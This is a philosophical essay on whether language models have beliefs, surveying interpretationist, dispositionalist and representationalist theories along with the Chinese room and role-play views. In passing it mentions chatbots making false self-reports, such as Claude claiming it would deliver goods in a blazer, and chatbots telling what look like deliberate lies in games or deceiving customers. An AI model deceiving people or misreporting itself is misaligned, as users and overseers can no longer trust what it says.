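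Interpretationists disagree about how to handle the table and The Body. In *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021), Adam Pautz describes a theory by Robert Williams that requires a believer to have an inner state that plays the role of belief. Interpretation then settles only what that state is about. This would exclude both systems if they have no such states, but it gives up the idea that being interpretable is enough for having beliefs. Cameron keeps that idea, accepts that both systems are thinkers, and argues that the intuition that they aren't can be discredited. It is hard to know how far to trust intuitions about a machine too large to fit in the universe.

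### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

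Searle's premises are that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, and that he doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing it. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, which also requires a grasp of what the symbols mean. Showing that the room lacks beliefs takes a further step, since a dog can presumably believe that there is food in its bowl without understanding any sentence. But the room's only apparent connection with Beijing is through written characters, and if those mean nothing to the room, it is hard to see how it could believe anything about Beijing.

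The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, which may understand Chinese as a whole. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it either. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

Defenders of the reply can say that the man's head now contains two sets of beliefs. Suppose he is indoors and someone tells him in Chinese that the building is on fire. He writes, in excellent Chinese, that everyone should leave at once, but he stays in his chair. The man doesn't believe there is a fire, so any such belief must belong to a second believer. Searle found a second believer hard to take seriously. An interpretationist has less reason to reject the idea, because the written answers still form an interpretable pattern. But the pattern is more limited than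 an ordinary person's, since the apparent belief about the fire leads only to more writing.

Of the four cases, Searle's Chinese room is the most like a language model. A clerk with a pencil could calculate a model's next token without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. For a model that uses all of its 10^12 parameters, this would take about 2 × 10^12 multiplications and additions, or more than 60,000 years at one a second. Dennett suspected that Searle's story persuades people because they picture a man leafing through a book and forget how much memory and knowledge of the world the rules would have to contain. The size of the calculation makes the man's ignorance look like weak evidence about whether the whole system understands Chinese, though it doesn't prove that anything does.

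A model connected to a building's alarms could respond to a fire as well as talk about one. Searle thought this wouldn't give it understanding, because signals from a camera would just be more symbols to the man in his Chinese room. Bender and Koller (2020) raise a similar worry about meaning with the story of an octopus that learns to imitate messages on an undersea cable.

### The actor

An actor playing King Lear shouts at a storm. He behaves like someone who believes it is raining, although he knows the storm is staged. The example requires only that his behaviour fits the belief and that he doesn't hold it, and nobody disputes either point. His words aren't sincere, because they don't express what he believes.

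An interpreter can work out whether the actor believes it is raining by looking at more of his behaviour. After the play he wipes off the stage rain and cycles home without a coat. Cameron also counts what a person would do in suitable situations that never arise, such as how the actor would behave if the scenery caught fire.

An actor who would never drop the part is a harder case. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and it seems just as possible to imagine people who show pain perfectly but never feel it. Block doubts that ordinary pretence could work this way for intelligence, since pretending to be intelligent that well would seem to require intelligence. The same is true of belief. The actor doesn't believe that it is raining, but he must have many other beliefs about his lines, the audience and how an old king would behave in the rain. His case shows that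 someone can lack the belief his words suggest, but not that a system could act like a believer with no beliefs at all.

A language model that writes a flat-earther's speeches for a play is much like the actor who delivers them. Developers also give it a lasting role as a helpful assistant. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reports an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams that, if correct, means the model can't be sincere even in that role. Williams thought that people can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to assert it insincerely, and that machines lack the will to make such a choice. A chatbot can give the right answer in one conversation and tell what looks like a deliberate lie in another when a game calls for it, but philosophers disagree about whether this involves a choice.

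### "It just predicts the next word"

Many people who deny that chatbots have beliefs say that a language model just predicts the next word. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives an early version of this argument. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She asks a chatbot and gets the same answer, but the model inside it has in effect answered a different question, about which words are likely to come next in text of the kind that people write. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model also predicts "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know.

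Shanahan separates the bare model from the complete system that users talk to. He thinks attributing knowledge to the bare model is a category mistake. Attributing beliefs to a simple chatbot at least makes sense, but he thinks it is wrong, because the chatbot can't check what it says against the world. A person can check a claim about a place by looking at a map or asking somebody who has been there. In his view, nothing can have beliefs about our shared world unless it can update them in light of evidence from that world. His argument therefore depends on more than the fact that models predict words.

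In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies that he had dismissed chatbots as mere predictors, though he regrets some of his earlier wording. He says he is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word fits best when, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water and another person walks over, looks in and reports back. A text-only chatbot can't look in the pot. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. Today's chatbots can examine a photograph of the pot, search the web and run programs, so by his standard they are better candidates for belief than those of 2022.

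One argument against attributing beliefs to a language model is that if a complete account of its computations explains its output, beliefs seem to have nothing left to explain. In *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, Shevlin (2026) replies with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels: computational (what the system does), algorithmic (the procedure it uses) and implementational (the physical machinery). In the human sense of temperature, for instance, the task is to detect whether it is too hot or too cold. The procedure compares the activity of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and the machinery is nerves in the skin and regions of the brain.

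These descriptions can all be true at once, along with a psychological description. Bob can believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda even if we can fully describe his neurons. Shevlin concludes that nobody can rule out beliefs in a language model just by pointing out that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. This is a good answer to the blunt argument, which would also imply that Bob has no beliefs. But it doesn't show that the model has beliefs, since a calculator also has a task, a procedure and some machinery.

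Shevlin accepts that a system's internal workings sometimes matter. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many can accurately judge whether one drawing is a rotated version of another. We say that they do the task without mental imagery, not that they have a different sort of it. Shevlin calls concepts like mental imagery "deep" because they depend on how a system does something. He suggests that belief and desire are "shallow", depending mainly on broad patterns of behaviour and function. He draws a comparison with "swim" and "fly", noting that people readily say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim.

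Block and the interpretationists disagree about whether belief is shallow, so Shevlin's distinction can't settle their dispute. Shevlin acknowledges that others treat belief as deep. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, think that contrary evidence puts a believer into an unpleasant state that motivates her to do something about it. Shevlin thinks a language model is unlikely to meet such criteria.

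Appealing to Marr's levels doesn't answer a narrower debunking argument. Chatbots often talk about their own thoughts and feelings, but they learned from text in which people constantly do the same, so one would expect them to talk this way whether or not the reports were true. Some of what they say about themselves is plainly false. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. So if a chatbot says "I believe that Paris is the capital of France", the words "I believe" add little to the evidence from its other answers that it believes this.

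### Make-believe and role play

Mallory argues that we often treat chatbots like fictional characters. Readers can say what Sherlock Holmes believes without thinking he exists. On widely held theories of meaning, words are meaningful only if the speaker has intentions, follows conventions or stands in the right causal relations to things. Mallory thinks that today's chatbots fail these tests, so their words are literally meaningless, and that users pretend the words mean something, as a child pretends a doll is a baby.

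People can learn real facts from a game like this. If someone says that Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, the listener learns where the town is, although neither thinks Italy is a boot. Likewise, a user can learn from a chatbot that Paris is the capital of France even if the chatbot neither means nor believes it. Mallory says the same of calculators, which "answer" our questions only in a game.

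Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. If she had really believed she had met a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

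This may well be right about ELIZA. Mallory argues that if users of modern chatbots aren't engaging in make-believe, they are deluded on a massive scale. But that follows only if the chatbots' words are meaningless, which depends partly on whether chatbots have beliefs and intentions. Some users also don't seem to be pretending. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

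In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that the chatbot, rather than its user, is pretending. It plays a character, and when asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable assistant would say that. In their view, it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the parts, so the chatbot can't literally lie or make an honest mistake. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup calls France the world champions, it is playing a well-informed person from the standpoint of 2018.

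Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part in advance. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it never had one object in mind. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to one object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, and many current systems do write out private reasoning before they answer.

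This is good evidence that the chatbot had no belief about which object it had chosen. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot has no belief about the capital of France, because a good model will answer "Paris" every time if a user regenerates the answer twenty times. A model that is only playing a character can make up a secret object as it goes along, but it still needs accurate information about geography to answer geography questions reliably.

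Shevlin raises a related objection, which Shanahan and colleagues also recognise. When an actor plays an angry man, we can explain the character's behaviour by what the actor intends and knows. Similarly, a novelist with real beliefs works out what the characters would do. If a language model has no beliefs or intentions, something else has to explain why we can predict its characters so well by attributing beliefs to them.

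A language model may seem to have beliefs because its training text is full of people acting on theirs, and the model combines those patterns. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealists' game "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can make sense although no one planned it. He thinks this explanation fits base models, which drift between voices, but fits current assistants less well because they keep a consistent character, take in new information and cooperate with other agents.

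The objection is strong against the claim that it is all pretence, because something in the model has to keep track of the facts the character relies on. But whatever does this need not have beliefs of its own, the way an actor does. The model might hold the information in a form that falls short of belief, or the beliefs might belong to the character, if characters can have them.

Shevlin also thinks it is hard to keep treating chatbots as fiction. Unlike novels, companion apps such as Replika reply to their users. They use "I" and emotional language and are built to encourage a relationship, so a user who wants to remember that it is a performance has to keep suppressing her ordinary social reactions. Designers therefore have a reason not to count on users staying detached. This difficulty doesn't bear on whether the chatbot believes anything, since the view that chatbots are fiction could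 be true even if it is hard to live by.

### Belief in several dimensions

Shevlin suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He doesn't think they must believe things in just the way humans do. He compares belief with vision. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell. Someone who studies only vertebrates might include the vertebrate kind in the definition of sight, but someone who studies sight in all animals needs a broader definition. Similarly, psychologists might look for the mechanism of human belief, while others look for what human belief has in common with states of a language model.

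The broader search might include too much, such as the "beliefs" of a chess computer. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to the game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions.

Shevlin also thinks we should stop treating belief as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Human beliefs already vary. A political conviction may last for decades and form part of someone's identity, while a belief about where she left her glasses disappears once she finds them. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't ask where the real one has gone. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such delusions are halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin adopts his idea that a state can be more or less like a typical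 belief in several respects, which might include how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries.

A chatbot's state about Paris might then score low on emotion but high on reasoning, since the chatbot can use it to plan a trip or correct a pupil. What a user tells it about her move to Lyon may last only as long as the conversation. This describes the chatbot better than a yes or no answer about whether it believes, and it shows both how the chatbot resembles a person and how it differs.

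But the approach leaves open how much each dimension counts, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the chatbot believes that Paris is the capital. Sometimes people need a definite answer, for instance when a court has to decide whether a chatbot deceived a customer. Shevlin answers that the law often sets a practical standard without first settling the metaphysics, as it does with free will. For deception by a chatbot, he thinks the standard should depend on stable patterns of behaviour across different contexts.

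## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will say so, and will argue with a friend who calls it safe. She will also skate warily, shudder, imagine falling in and warn other skaters. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave roughly this list in 1949, and thought that believing the ice is thin consists in being prone to do all these things. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* explains that Ryle called such dispositions "multi-track" because they show up in many kinds of behaviour.

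A disposition is a tendency to do something if a certain condition holds. A driver can be disposed to lose her temper when her car won't start, even on a morning when it starts at once. Most of the dispositions that make up a belief are never exercised, because the relevant conditions never arise.

Schwitzgebel has developed Ryle's idea into a view he calls liberal dispositionalism. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A woman who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees a pair, and think less of a friend's taste if he wears them. The view is "liberal" because it counts feelings and thoughts as well as outward behaviour.

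Nobody could list all the dispositions that make up a belief. A woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous might wear them to put off a suitor, so being disposed to wear them in that situation is also part of her belief. And she might keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of his new pair. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) describes a similar case, in which Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to tell a thirsty guest. His silence doesn't count against his believing it, because the rest of the pattern is intact and he will go to the fridge once the guest has left. If he had no reason to lie, understood the question and still said there was no beer, we would conclude that he didn't know about it.

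For some beliefs, what a person says hardly matters. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) considers a man who believes he is God's gift to women. The man may never think those words, and may not even believe in God, but he expects women to welcome his advances and explains away their rejections.

### Why the machinery doesn't matter

Schwitzgebel calls his position "superficialism" about belief. Whether someone has a belief depends entirely on surface facts, meaning what she is disposed to do, think and consciously experience. Her neurons and the low-level workings of her mind matter only because they support those dispositions. Interpretationism is superficial too, but it counts only behavior as part of the surface. Schwitzgebel points out that on Davidson's and Dennett's views, a block of balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always behaved like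 a person who does. On his own view, it would also need the right thoughts and feelings.

Schwitzgebel supports this with an imaginary alien that comes across an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils in horror, thinks less of anyone who wears them, and would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke. It feels what a person would feel, but its internal workings are as different from a person's as possible. He expects most people to say that the alien believes the dungarees are hideous.

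He also describes the reverse case. A 22nd-century brain scanner finds a sentence stored in Andi's head that means "newborn giraffes are six feet tall". But if someone asks her, Andi says they are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. It would be odd to insist that she believes the stored sentence, and most representationalists needn't, because they require a belief to play a causal role and this sentence plays none. The alien is a harder case for them because they have to say that its belief depends on what is inside it.

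Schwitzgebel's other argument is practical. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, whose mind has a different architecture, only "schmelieves" it. Anyone buying either of them a birthday present would want a word for what they have in common. People would also use that word for new acquaintances, whose brains they haven't examined. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word, or should be. This is a good argument about what friends need from the word, but a psychologist who studies memory may need a narrower word. In reply to a reader of *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) agrees that there is a choice of terminology to be made on practical grounds.

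### Defining mental words together

The umbrella man's belief about rain affects what he does only in combination with his desire to stay dry. Defining either one in terms of dispositions therefore requires mentioning the other, so the definitions seem circular.

In 1972, the American philosopher David Lewis showed how to avoid this using Ramsification, a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. It resembles solving simultaneous equations. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 each give *x* only in terms of *y*, but together they fix *x* as 6 and *y* as 4.

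Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, works through the method for pain, and it works the same way for belief. One begins with a small theory that uses the mental words freely. Rain on the window tends to cause the belief that it is raining, putting on a good suit tends to cause the desire to stay dry, and the two together tend to cause a man to take an umbrella. Then one replaces the belief with *x*₁ and the desire with *x*₂, and says only that there are two such states:

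∃*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ (rain on the window tends to cause *x*₁, and putting on a suit tends to cause *x*₂, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ together tend to cause taking an umbrella)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". If *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) stands for everything inside the brackets, the definition of the belief is

*S* believes that it is raining if and only if ∃*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ (*T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) and *S* is in *x*₁)

Putting *x*₂ in the last clause defines the desire instead. Neither definition uses a mental word on its right-hand side, so the circularity is gone.

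This toy theory is far too small, because an umbrella dispenser with a rain sensor and a suit sensor would satisfy it. To exclude the dispenser, the theory needs many more clauses about how the belief combines with other beliefs and desires, and about what the man does when he has no umbrella.

In his earlier paper, Schwitzgebel accepted this circularity because he wasn't trying to replace talk of beliefs with something else. More recently, he has said that Ramsification could ideally remove all terms for cognitive states at once, leaving only behaviour and conscious experience. Belief* depends more heavily on Ramsification because it excludes experience, so only behaviour is left to define it.

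Schlosser takes the letters in the definition to stand for inner states that cause the behaviour. On that reading, Block's lookup table might fail the definition despite its perfect answers, because nothing in it corresponds to the separate states. Schwitzgebel treats the letters as placeholders in a pattern, which keeps his view superficial but makes the table harder to exclude.

### Whether a chatbot believes* that Paris is the capital

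Schwitzgebel lists five conditions that would together be enough for a language model to have a belief*. For the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, the first is that the model consistently names Paris when asked. The answer should be the same if the question is in French, contains a spelling mistake or asks for the seat of government.

The model must also frequently bring the fact up when it is relevant to something else. If a user wants to visit several French ministries in one day, the model should suggest staying in Paris, even if the user hasn't mentioned a capital.

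A model that believes* that Paris is the capital of France should rarely deny it or write something that a reader would take as an admission of ignorance. The same goes for obvious consequences. If a model also believes* that Paris is inland, it fails this test when it answers "Paris" but tells a pupil that the French capital is on the Mediterranean. A denial in a piece of alternative history is excused, much as Joe's silence about the beer is.

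Another condition concerns inference. If the model believes* that the Louvre is in Paris and a user asks for museums in the French capital, it should commonly conclude that the Louvre is one of them. Schwitzgebel also accepts a model that doesn't write the conclusion immediately but enters a state that makes it easier to write later. His conditions mention a state inside the model only here, and they describe it purely by its effect on later text.

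Finally, these dispositions have to be fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence. It shouldn't switch to Lyon because the conversation is long or the user sounds annoyed. A reliable report that the French parliament had moved the capital would be a good reason to switch.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 answered questions about Paris well enough to have the belief*, but that they did not do as well on every topic. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Someone who read only the conclusion would have missed the earlier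 mistake.

Both models are now old, and newer ones are much better, so the boundary between what models believe* and what they merely say will have moved. Schwitzgebel doesn't think any exact rule could locate it. An attribution only has to be good enough for its purpose, and a chemistry teacher may reasonably demand more than a quizmaster.

### When part of the pattern is missing

People's dispositions don't always fit together either. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies it. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and doesn't believe his denials. In some moods she tells her therapist that he smokes, and in others she takes it back. Schwitzgebel thinks that someone could know everything about Geraldine and still have no yes-or-no answer about whether she believes that her son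 smokes. She is in between believing it and not believing it.

Geraldine's mixed dispositions differ from a middling credence. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if her son smokes marijuana. Someone with a steady credence of 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents for it at any time of day. Geraldine might pay 10 cents at lunch and 90 cents at two in the morning. Those prices average 50 cents, but at both times she is less unsure than someone with a credence of 0.5.

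Sometimes a person has only some of the dispositions that make up a belief because she doesn't know related facts. A child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She will get the date right in a quiz, but she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. Whether we should say she believes the sentence depends on whether we are interested in her quiz score or her grasp of history. A language model that repeats a sentence from its training text but can't draw conclusions from it would be in a similar position.

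In other cases, people don't live by what they say. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines Daniel, a graduate student who passionately insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors. But Daniel is deferential to doctors and lawyers, and when he tries to be nice to a man clearing tables in a diner, he is condescending. Philosophers he calls intellectualists would say that Daniel believes what he sincerely endorses. Schwitzgebel says Daniel is in between believing it and not believing it, partly because using the word "belief" this way encourages people to examine how they live.

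Moore (2023) argues in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that in-between cases are Schwitzgebel's main argument for his account, but that the account handles them no better than representationalism does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) offer a representationalist explanation in *Against dispositionalism*. They think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. On this view, Geraldine has both beliefs, and the situation affects which one she retrieves. This goes further towards explaining why her behaviour changes, whereas Schwitzgebel only describes how. But it needs evidence that she has two separate stores, and her changing behaviour alone doesn't show that.

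Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Someone can forget the name "Paris" for a moment and still believe that Paris is the capital of France. Conversely, a programmer could write one line of code that prints "Paris" whenever a user types "What is the capital of France?". The program would always answer that question correctly, but it would output nothing if asked where to find French ministries and museums, or whether a pupil who wrote "Marseille" was right.

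We attribute beliefs because people with some of the dispositions usually have the others. If most people were like Geraldine, we could predict little about what someone would do at night from what she said at lunch. Many connected dispositions are therefore much better evidence than one correct answer, especially if they hold across many kinds of situation. With a language model, the direct question may even be the least informative, because the model's training text probably contained that very question with its answer.

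### Whether belief requires consciousness

Schwitzgebel keeps belief* separate from belief because he thinks that belief proper involves experience. He imagines someone who says that plaid dungarees are hideous and refuses to wear them, but who, whenever she sees a pair, feels secret delight or just hears a trumpet. Most people would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. When we wonder what a friend believes, we often want to know what she privately thinks, for instance about a new boyfriend's dungarees. Schwitzgebel concludes that a system with no experience would lack so much of the pattern that it could be at best a borderline believer.

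Schwitzgebel is more lenient about missing behaviour than about missing feelings. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have thoughts and hopes about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel is willing to count them as believers because their incapacity excuses the lack of behaviour. By the same reasoning, a machine's inability to feel might excuse its lack of feelings. He could answer that experience matters more to belief than behaviour does, but he also says that we often care a good deal more about how people behave than about their inner lives. He has no strong objection to a version of superficialism that counts behaviour alone.

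Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever leave consciousness out of *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They say it is too hard to treat briefly, and they doubt that the word picks out any single thing. They add that researchers have learned a lot about animal minds without deciding which animals are conscious. These are good reasons for studying belief separately, but they don't show that a system without experience could have beliefs.

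Schwitzgebel doesn't expect people to agree soon about whether AI systems are conscious, and he introduced belief* partly so that they can talk about these systems in the meantime. In his example, a nurse's robot assistant leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot returns to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. People on the ward will say that the robot thought the pills were there. They are unlikely to say "belief*" in conversation, and Schwitzgebel predicts that the word "belief" will gradually come to cover such robots. This change in usage wouldn't show whether the robots were conscious.

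### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever argue for a much stronger conclusion, starting from what any user can see. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers correctly. When asked for help planning a weekend in Paris, it suggests what to do and in what order. When told that it has credited a book to the wrong philosopher, it admits the mistake and updates its answer.

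Cappelen and Dever then argue from these abilities to others. In their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions, and having intentions involves having goals. A system can reason if it selects actions that serve its goals and answers that fit the questions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

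Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it is Madrid. They reply that teachers use tests to find out what pupils know, and that it would be special pleading to treat Claude's answers differently without a reason. They also argue that if Claude knew nothing, its continuing success would look like a fluke. This second argument is weaker, because a printed atlas is reliable about capitals without knowing anything, and nobody thinks its accuracy is a fluke.

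Unlike Schwitzgebel, Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as strong evidence of belief. Suppose someone finds Jones standing over a corpse and holding a knife. Jones might be innocent, but that bare possibility doesn't make it unreasonable to think he killed the victim. Similarly, they argue, the bare possibility of a mindless lookup table that talks sensibly doesn't weaken the evidence that ChatGPT has a mind. A sceptic would need to identify what the table lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

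Many sceptics will object to an earlier step, the claim that ChatGPT understands the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and they would put the success rate well above 99%. Hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has beliefs. Some people may have thought ELIZA had a mind, but not for long.

This record is less impressive than it sounds, because until recently anything that could keep up a long conversation was a person. A birdwatcher who has recognised owls by their hoots for thirty years may never have been wrong, but that is little evidence that she could tell an owl from a recording. Cappelen and Dever recognise that people might be detecting something that merely accompanies having a mind, such as being human. They answer that audiences readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But those creatures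 talk and act much as people do, and training a language model on human writing reproduces this behaviour whether or not the model has a mind.

### Whether dispositions are only effects of belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that dispositionalists confuse belief with its effects, like someone who thinks measles consists of spots and a fever when a virus causes both. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to fetch a beer leads to action only when a mental event triggers it. They think that this event is the activation of a stored representation, and that having the belief means standing in the right relation to that representation.

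Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum develop this point as a dilemma. A dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the dispositions. If that is something in the brain, they reply that nobody has found general rules matching beliefs to brain areas. If it is something psychological, the obvious candidates are representations, and the dispositionalist has accepted their view. The dispositionalist could instead deny that beliefs cause anything, but then he can't explain inference, in which believing that P, and that if P then Q, causes a person to believe that Q.

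Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment from the 1950s in which people sorted a deck of cards. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of the sorters' beliefs. Someone with the second instruction who sees a spade has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that the sorter is disposed to sort slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

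Schwitzgebel accepts that something inside a person explains her dispositions, and that it may involve representations, but he denies that this is what makes her a believer. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* he replies that representationalists face a dilemma of their own. If they say that any system with the full pattern of dispositions thereby has the right representation, their view is effectively dispositionalism. If they require particular machinery, they are relying on an unconfirmed assumption about how the mind works. They may also have to deny that an alien believed there was beer in the fridge, even though it said so, went to get one and was surprised to find none.

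He also denies that causal talk requires beliefs to be separate inner causes. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is a good explanation, although fragility isn't a part of the glass. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that dispositions can explain things in this looser way, as when a man's conscientiousness helps explain why he has no credit card debt. But they want a theory of belief to explain step by step how the behaviour comes about.

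The card-sorting result supports them in the case of people, because it suggests that a sorter's beliefs about her task have a structure that affects her speed. It doesn't show that a creature with a different structure would have no beliefs. This matters for language models, which may process "Paris is the capital of France" quite differently from people even when they give the same answers.

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko takes a position between the two sides. According to Schwitzgebel, Posłajko thinks people ordinarily use "belief" to mean a stored inner state that causes behaviour. If there are no such states, or they don't form a natural kind, the ordinary concept is misleading and needs revision. Posłajko calls this anti-realism, though he thinks people are wrong only about what sort of thing a belief is. He still says that beliefs exist and that attributing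 them can be useful and true.

Schwitzgebel answers that the ordinary concept of belief isn't that definite. People talk as if beliefs were stored in the head, but they would also attribute beliefs to an alien without asking what was in its head. Philosophers can define belief more precisely as either something stored or a pattern of dispositions, and he thinks there are practical reasons to choose dispositions. He also thinks a category can be real without being a natural kind. Fish, for example, are a real category even though they don't form a single branch of the tree of life, since a salmon is more closely related to a human than to a shark.

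If Posłajko is right, we can apply the word "belief" to machines when that is useful, because no deeper fact about what belief is rules it out. Schwitzgebel thinks Posłajko should therefore welcome talk of what robots believe, though Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing.

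## Belief as an inner representation

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that there is a deeper fact about what belief is. Suppose Mary walks to the fridge because she is thirsty and believes that there is orange juice in it. On Fodor's view, something in Mary's head means that there is orange juice in the fridge, and it helps cause her to get up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives his definition, which in slightly simplified form is

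*S* believes that P if and only if there is a mental representation *R* such that *R* means that P and *R* is in *S*'s belief box

The "belief box" is shorthand for the causal role of belief, not a place in the brain. A representation is in Mary's belief box if she uses it as a premise when she reasons and combines it with her desires when she decides what to do. If the same representation were in her "desire box", she would try to make it true, perhaps by buying some juice. The definition therefore separates what a state means from what kind of attitude it is.

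Each occurrence of a representation in someone's thinking is a token of it. In the same way, a sentence can contain two tokens of the word "the". (These inner tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text, also called tokens, that a language model processes.) Fodor thought that mental representations belong to an inner language, Mentalese, in which complex representations have simpler ones as parts. When Mary works out that Moby Dick is a mammal, a token meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale together cause a third, which means that Moby Dick is a mammal.

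Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, though they have never considered it and probably have no representation of it in their heads. Fodor answered that his definition covers only beliefs that are causing something. Until somebody raises the question, the belief about elephants affects nothing, so his definition does not require a representation of it.

Dennett had a different objection. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system uses from the rules by which it manipulates them. The program represents the positions of the pieces, and its habit with the queen results from how it processes them. Since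 the program never consults a rule about the queen, Fodor's theory doesn't require it to contain a representation of one.

### What inner tokens explain

Suppose a program answers geography questions by picking capitals at random, and one evening it gets twenty right in a row, giving the same answers as someone who knows her capitals. A dispositionalist can say that the program was never disposed to answer correctly, as another evening would show. A representationalist can also say that the program lacks a state that stands for Paris being the capital of France. In the person, one such state underlies everything she is disposed to say and do about it. This explains why she has all these dispositions together, and why they would all change if she learned that the capital had moved.

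Fodor also wanted to explain how a physical object can reason sensibly when none of its parts understands anything. Some rules of logic depend only on the form of a sentence but always lead from truths to truths. For example, one rule lets us infer "A" from any sentence of the form "A and B". A machine can apply this rule without knowing what A and B mean. If the brain does something similar with sentences of Mentalese, its thoughts will follow from one another in ways that fit their meanings. The theory would also explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since both thoughts have the same parts.

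Not every mental representation has to resemble a sentence. Rats probably find their way around with something like a map, and some philosophers think that beliefs are maps too. But people can easily believe, for example, that either the bridge is open or the ferry is running, and it is hard to see how a map could show that. Many cognitive scientists therefore think the mind uses several formats.

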